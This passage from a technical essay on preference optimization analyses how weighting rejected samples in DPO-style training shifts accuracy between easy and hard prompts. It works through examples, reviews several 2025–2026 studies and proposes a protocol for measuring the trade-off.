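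If training only removes the rejected answer, the other probabilities scale up to fill the gap, and accuracy becomes 0.90/0.95 on A and 0.10/0.40 on B. If lowering the rejected answer's probability also reduces the correct answer's to 0.4 of its former value before rescaling, accuracy is instead 0.36/(0.36 + 0.05) on A and 0.04/(0.04 + 0.30) on B.

| | Prompt A | Prompt B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
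| Before training | 90.0% | 10.0% | 50.0% |
| Rejected answer removed | 94.7% | 25.0% | 59.9% |
| Correct answer also keeps only 0.4 | 87.8% | 11.8% | 49.8% |

In the last row, the easy prompt gets worse and the hard one gets better, while the average suggests that training did almost nothing.

To find the point where each prompt breaks even, write C for the probability of the correct answer, O for that of the other wrong answers and k for the fraction of its weight that the correct answer keeps. The new accuracy is kC/(kC + O). Setting this equal to C gives kC + O = k, so

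k = O / (1 − C)

This is 0.05/0.10 = 1/2 for prompt A and 0.30/0.90 = 1/3 for prompt B. If k is between 1/3 and 1/2, training lowers accuracy on A and raises it on B.

Since 1 − C is the total probability of all wrong answers, the break-even value is the share of the model's errors that training does not remove. The prompt's difficulty doesn't matter in itself. Prompt B can tolerate more drag because the rejected answer accounts for two thirds of its errors, compared with half on A. If the model gave B's rejected answer 20% of the time and other wrong answers 70% of the time, the break-even value would be 0.78. At k = 0.4, accuracy on B would then fall from 10% to 5.4%. So a heavy rejected weight suits hard prompts with one dominant mistake, but it could easily hurt hard prompts with many different mistakes.

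The example also assumes that k is the same for both prompts, which the squeezing effect gives us reason to doubt. Suppose each of the three outcomes (correct, rejected and other) is a single output with its own free logit, and take one gradient step of size one that only pushes down the rejected answer. Accuracy on A rises from 90% to 96.9%, because the squeezing effect moves probability to the most likely output, which on A is the correct answer. Accuracy on B rises only from 10% to 12.0%, while the probability of the other wrong answers rises from 30% to 44%. The easy prompt therefore gains more in this model, and the trade-off appears only if the drag through shared parameters is strong enough to outweigh that advantage.

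The way developers build pairs may also increase the risk of losses on easy prompts. Developers often sample five responses and use a reward model to choose the best and worst. On prompt A, all five are correct 59% of the time (0.9⁵), so most pairs reject a correct answer, and a heavier rejected weight lowers that answer's probability more. On prompt B, all five are wrong 59% of the time, so most pairs teach the model to prefer one wrong answer to another. A reliable checker can remove both kinds of pair, leaving 41% on each prompt.

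### Do hard prompts help DPO?

Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization*, tested whether hard prompts are useful in training. They sampled ten responses to each prompt in UltraFeedback, scored them with a reward model, and treated a low average score as a sign of difficulty. For training, they paired the best and worst of five responses from the model itself. They then ran standard DPO on the hardest quarter of prompts and on three random sets of the same size drawn from the rest.

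The table shows the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2. The last column is the gain from hard prompts divided by the gain from easier ones.

| Model | Before DPO | Hardest quarter | Easier prompts, average | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3-8B-SFT | 18.10 | 24.23 | 29.53 | 54% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 17.63 | 25.96 | 28.62 | 76% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.75 | 34.31 | 34.76 | 96% |

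Training on hard prompts improved every model, but it helped Tulu and Mistral much less than training on easier prompts did. Both models also scored slightly higher when the researchers left the hardest quarter out of the full dataset. Difficulty made almost no difference for Llama, the strongest of the three.

The difficulty measure seems reasonable. GPT-4o's ratings put prompts in the same quarter as this measure more than 85% of the time. The hardest quarters for two models, each about 15,000 prompts, shared more than 9,000, compared with about 3,800 expected by chance. A low average reward could still reflect topics or styles that the reward model tends to score low, rather than difficulty.

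One explanation for the weak results is that the best of five responses to a hard prompt is often still bad, as on prompt B. But the scores did not improve when Xiao, Kim and colleagues chose the best of 20 responses for Tulu, or took the chosen samples from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Ordering prompts from easy to hard didn't help either, although that order worked for Pang and colleagues when they applied it to pairs. Training only on the easiest 30% of prompts raised the overall scores.

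The study measures which prompts are good for training using an average over all test prompts, so it doesn't show whether the trained models got better at hard prompts. The rejected weight was 1 in every run, and a different weight might have made the hard prompts more useful for training.

*DT-Guard* (2026), which trains a model to detect unsafe requests and responses, divides hard cases by whether the model ever gets them right. If no sampled answer is correct, the model trains on a supervised correction. If only some are correct, DPO pairs a correct answer with a wrong one, which avoids the pairs of two wrong answers that prompt B usually produces. The supervised stage raised the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, from 0.860 to 0.864, and DPO then raised it to 0.878. The two stages used different cases, so DPO's larger gain doesn't mean that it is the better loss for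 hard cases in general.

In online reinforcement learning, *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) increases the weight on correct answers only for hard prompts. It compares multipliers of 1.5, 2 and 2.5 with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that corresponds to a multiplier of 1. All three gave higher average accuracy than DAPO on Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. A multiplier of 2 did best, averaging 39.63% on the smaller model and 46.89% on the larger one.

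On hard prompts, doubling the weight on correct answers halves the relative weight on incorrect ones, but it also gives those prompts more influence on training. Under GRPO's scaling, it multiplies the average step by 1.9 for a prompt with 10% correct answers. The gain may therefore come from the hard prompts' greater influence. A run that multiplied the weights on both correct and incorrect answers would test this.

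### Results by difficulty

Yang and colleagues, Han and colleagues, Cho and colleagues, and Zeng and colleagues all ran weight sweeps, but none of the sweeps separates easy prompts from hard ones. The claim that extra weight on rejected samples helps on hard cases and hurts on easy ones is therefore based on the mechanism and on indirect evidence, and a good sweep could show that it is wrong.

Zhu and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. Training on incorrect samples alone preserved Pass@256 on MATH, a score that depends on problems the model very rarely solves. But those samples were freshly generated, so the result may not hold for a fixed dataset.

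*GAW-PO* reports results by benchmark rather than by difficulty. Its selective weights beat a uniform weight in coding, reasoning and general knowledge but made no clear difference in mathematics. The benchmarks differ in subject as well as difficulty, so these results don't show whether hard cases gained more. The comparison also can't show the effect of the penalty's strength, because both methods used the same average weight.

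*Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) found larger gains on hard benchmarks than on easier ones. Its method tests and labels each function in a program separately, whereas KTO gives the whole program one label. On a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model, this improved on KTO by 11.5% on BigCodeBench Hard and 7.7% on LiveCodeBench. On a 3-billion-parameter model, the gains were 11.3% and 9.5%, with little or no difference on easier benchmarks. A failed attempt at a hard problem may contain many correct functions, and a single label penalises them along with the faulty ones. Hard cases may therefore benefit more from penalising only the faulty functions than from increasing the penalty.

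The most useful results come from *FAR-DPO* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026), which tested a change to the balance between the chosen and rejected samples in each pair and reported the hardest targets separately. The models design cyclic peptides, short ring-shaped chains of amino acids that may be useful as drugs if they bind to a target protein. The main experiments use PepGLAD, a diffusion model, so the loss compares denoising errors.

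The researchers had the model generate 16 designs for each of 12,000 binding sites. They discarded designs with the wrong ring geometry, the wrong handedness or an unfavourable binding energy, and built 90,408 pairs from the rest. In each pair, the chosen design had to be clearly better than the rejected one on at least one of three measures (predicted binding, types of contact and atomic clashes) and not clearly worse on the others. They sorted the sites into four equal groups by difficulty, based on how well the original model's designs had done.

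FAR-DPO adds three things to standard DPO:

- Every batch has the same number of pairs from each difficulty group.
- Groups with a higher loss get more weight, in proportion to exp(τ × loss). At τ = 5, for example, a group whose loss is 0.2 higher gets 2.7 times the weight.
- If the model denoises a chosen design worse than the reference model does, the loss adds 0.2 times the increase in error.

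The first two change how much each group counts. The third, which Zhang and colleagues call anchoring, changes the balance between the chosen and rejected samples within a pair. When the penalty is active, it adds 0.2 to the chosen sample's coefficient and leaves the rejected sample's coefficient unchanged. If both parts measure the same error, the effective rejected weight drops from 1 to βs/(βs + 0.2).

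The test used 56 new targets, with 100 designs from each model for each target. A design succeeds if it passes the same three checks on geometry, handedness and energy. The hardest quarter has 14 targets. The last column can be calculated from the previous two because the groups are equal in size.

| Training | All targets | Hardest quarter | Other three quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.89% | 40.00% | 49.19% |
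| Standard DPO | 46.14% | 37.43% | 49.04% |
| Balanced batches | 49.21% | 43.86% | 50.99% |
| Balanced batches, anchoring | 50.32% | 43.14% | 52.71% |
| Balanced batches, group weights | 52.77% | 46.71% | 54.79% |
| All three (FAR-DPO) | 57.79% | 50.36% | 60.27% |

With standard DPO, results fell by 2.57 points on the hardest quarter of targets and barely changed on the rest, so it did not help the hardest targets at the expense of easy ones. The fall is only 36 designs out of 1,400 and could be due to chance.

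Standard DPO may have failed to raise the success rate because of how the researchers built the pairs. Both designs in every pair had already passed the three checks, so the rejected design also counted as a success. The loss lowers the probability of one successful design in favour of another, much as Razin and colleagues' safety training did with refusals. DPO did improve the properties the pairs compared, with better predicted binding and fewer clashes.

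Anchoring gives the most direct evidence on the rejected weight. Without group weights, it raised success on the easier three quarters of targets by 1.72 points and lowered it on the hardest quarter by 0.72. With group weights, it raised success by 5.48 points on the easier targets and 3.65 on the hardest, so hard targets can also gain from a lower effective rejected weight. In both comparisons, protecting the chosen sample helped easier targets more, as expected from the trade-off. The evidence is weak, since 0.72 points is about ten designs and the confidence intervals cover the choice of targets but not the variation between training runs.

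On PepGLAD, the full method helped hard and easy targets about equally, improving on the original model by 10.36 points on the hardest quarter and 11.08 on the rest. The gains were much smaller on PepFlow, a flow model, at 2.15 points on the hardest quarter and 1.43 on the rest.

### How to measure the trade-off

A direct test would train the same model on the same pairs with several rejected weights, say 0, 0.5, 0.8, 1, 1.2 and 1.5, and report accuracy by difficulty. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) sorts prompts into easy, medium and hard bands by the share of k sampled answers that are correct. It leaves out prompts where every answer is right or every answer is wrong, because they provide no learning signal in group-based training. An evaluation should include these prompts, because a model has the most to lose or gain on them.

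The developer should use the starting model to sort prompts into difficulty bands, as in FAR-DPO, and keep those bands fixed for every run. The developer should then draw new answers from the starting model to measure its accuracy in each band. If the answers used to set the bands also serve as the baseline, the hardest band will seem to improve even without training. For example, a model that answers a prompt correctly 10% of the time has a 43% chance of getting it wrong in all of eight samples. Measured against that baseline of zero, the next set of samples will on average show a gain of ten percentage points.

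Runs with different weights should also be compared at the same distance from the reference model. A larger b makes the rejected part of the update larger, so a run with a heavier weight may simply have moved further after the same number of steps. One solution is to save checkpoints often, measure the KL divergence from the reference on the model's own samples, and compare checkpoints with similar values. The divergence should also be reported for each band, because two runs with the same average may have moved by different amounts on easy and hard prompts.

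It would also help to measure k, the fraction of its weight that the correct answer keeps. This is possible without knowing any unnormalised weights. Count the correct answers and divide by the wrong answers other than the rejected one, before and after training. The ratio after training divided by the ratio before is k. In the two-prompt example, the ratio on A goes from 0.90/0.05 = 18 to 0.878/0.122 = 7.2, which gives 0.4. Comparing k with the break-even value O/(1 − C) would show whether drag caused a loss in accuracy, at least when training has removed nearly all of the rejected answer. (If a fraction q of it remains, the break-even value rises to (O + qR)/(1 − C), where R is the rejected answer's original probability.)

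To distinguish 90% from 88% accuracy in the easy band at about two standard errors, each run needs around 1,800 sampled answers, and more if they come from only a few prompts. Each weight also needs several training runs. If a higher rejected weight does trade accuracy on easy cases for accuracy on hard ones, accuracy should peak at a lower rejected weight in the easy band than in the hard band. If it peaks at the same weight in both, there is no reason to adjust the weight for difficulty.
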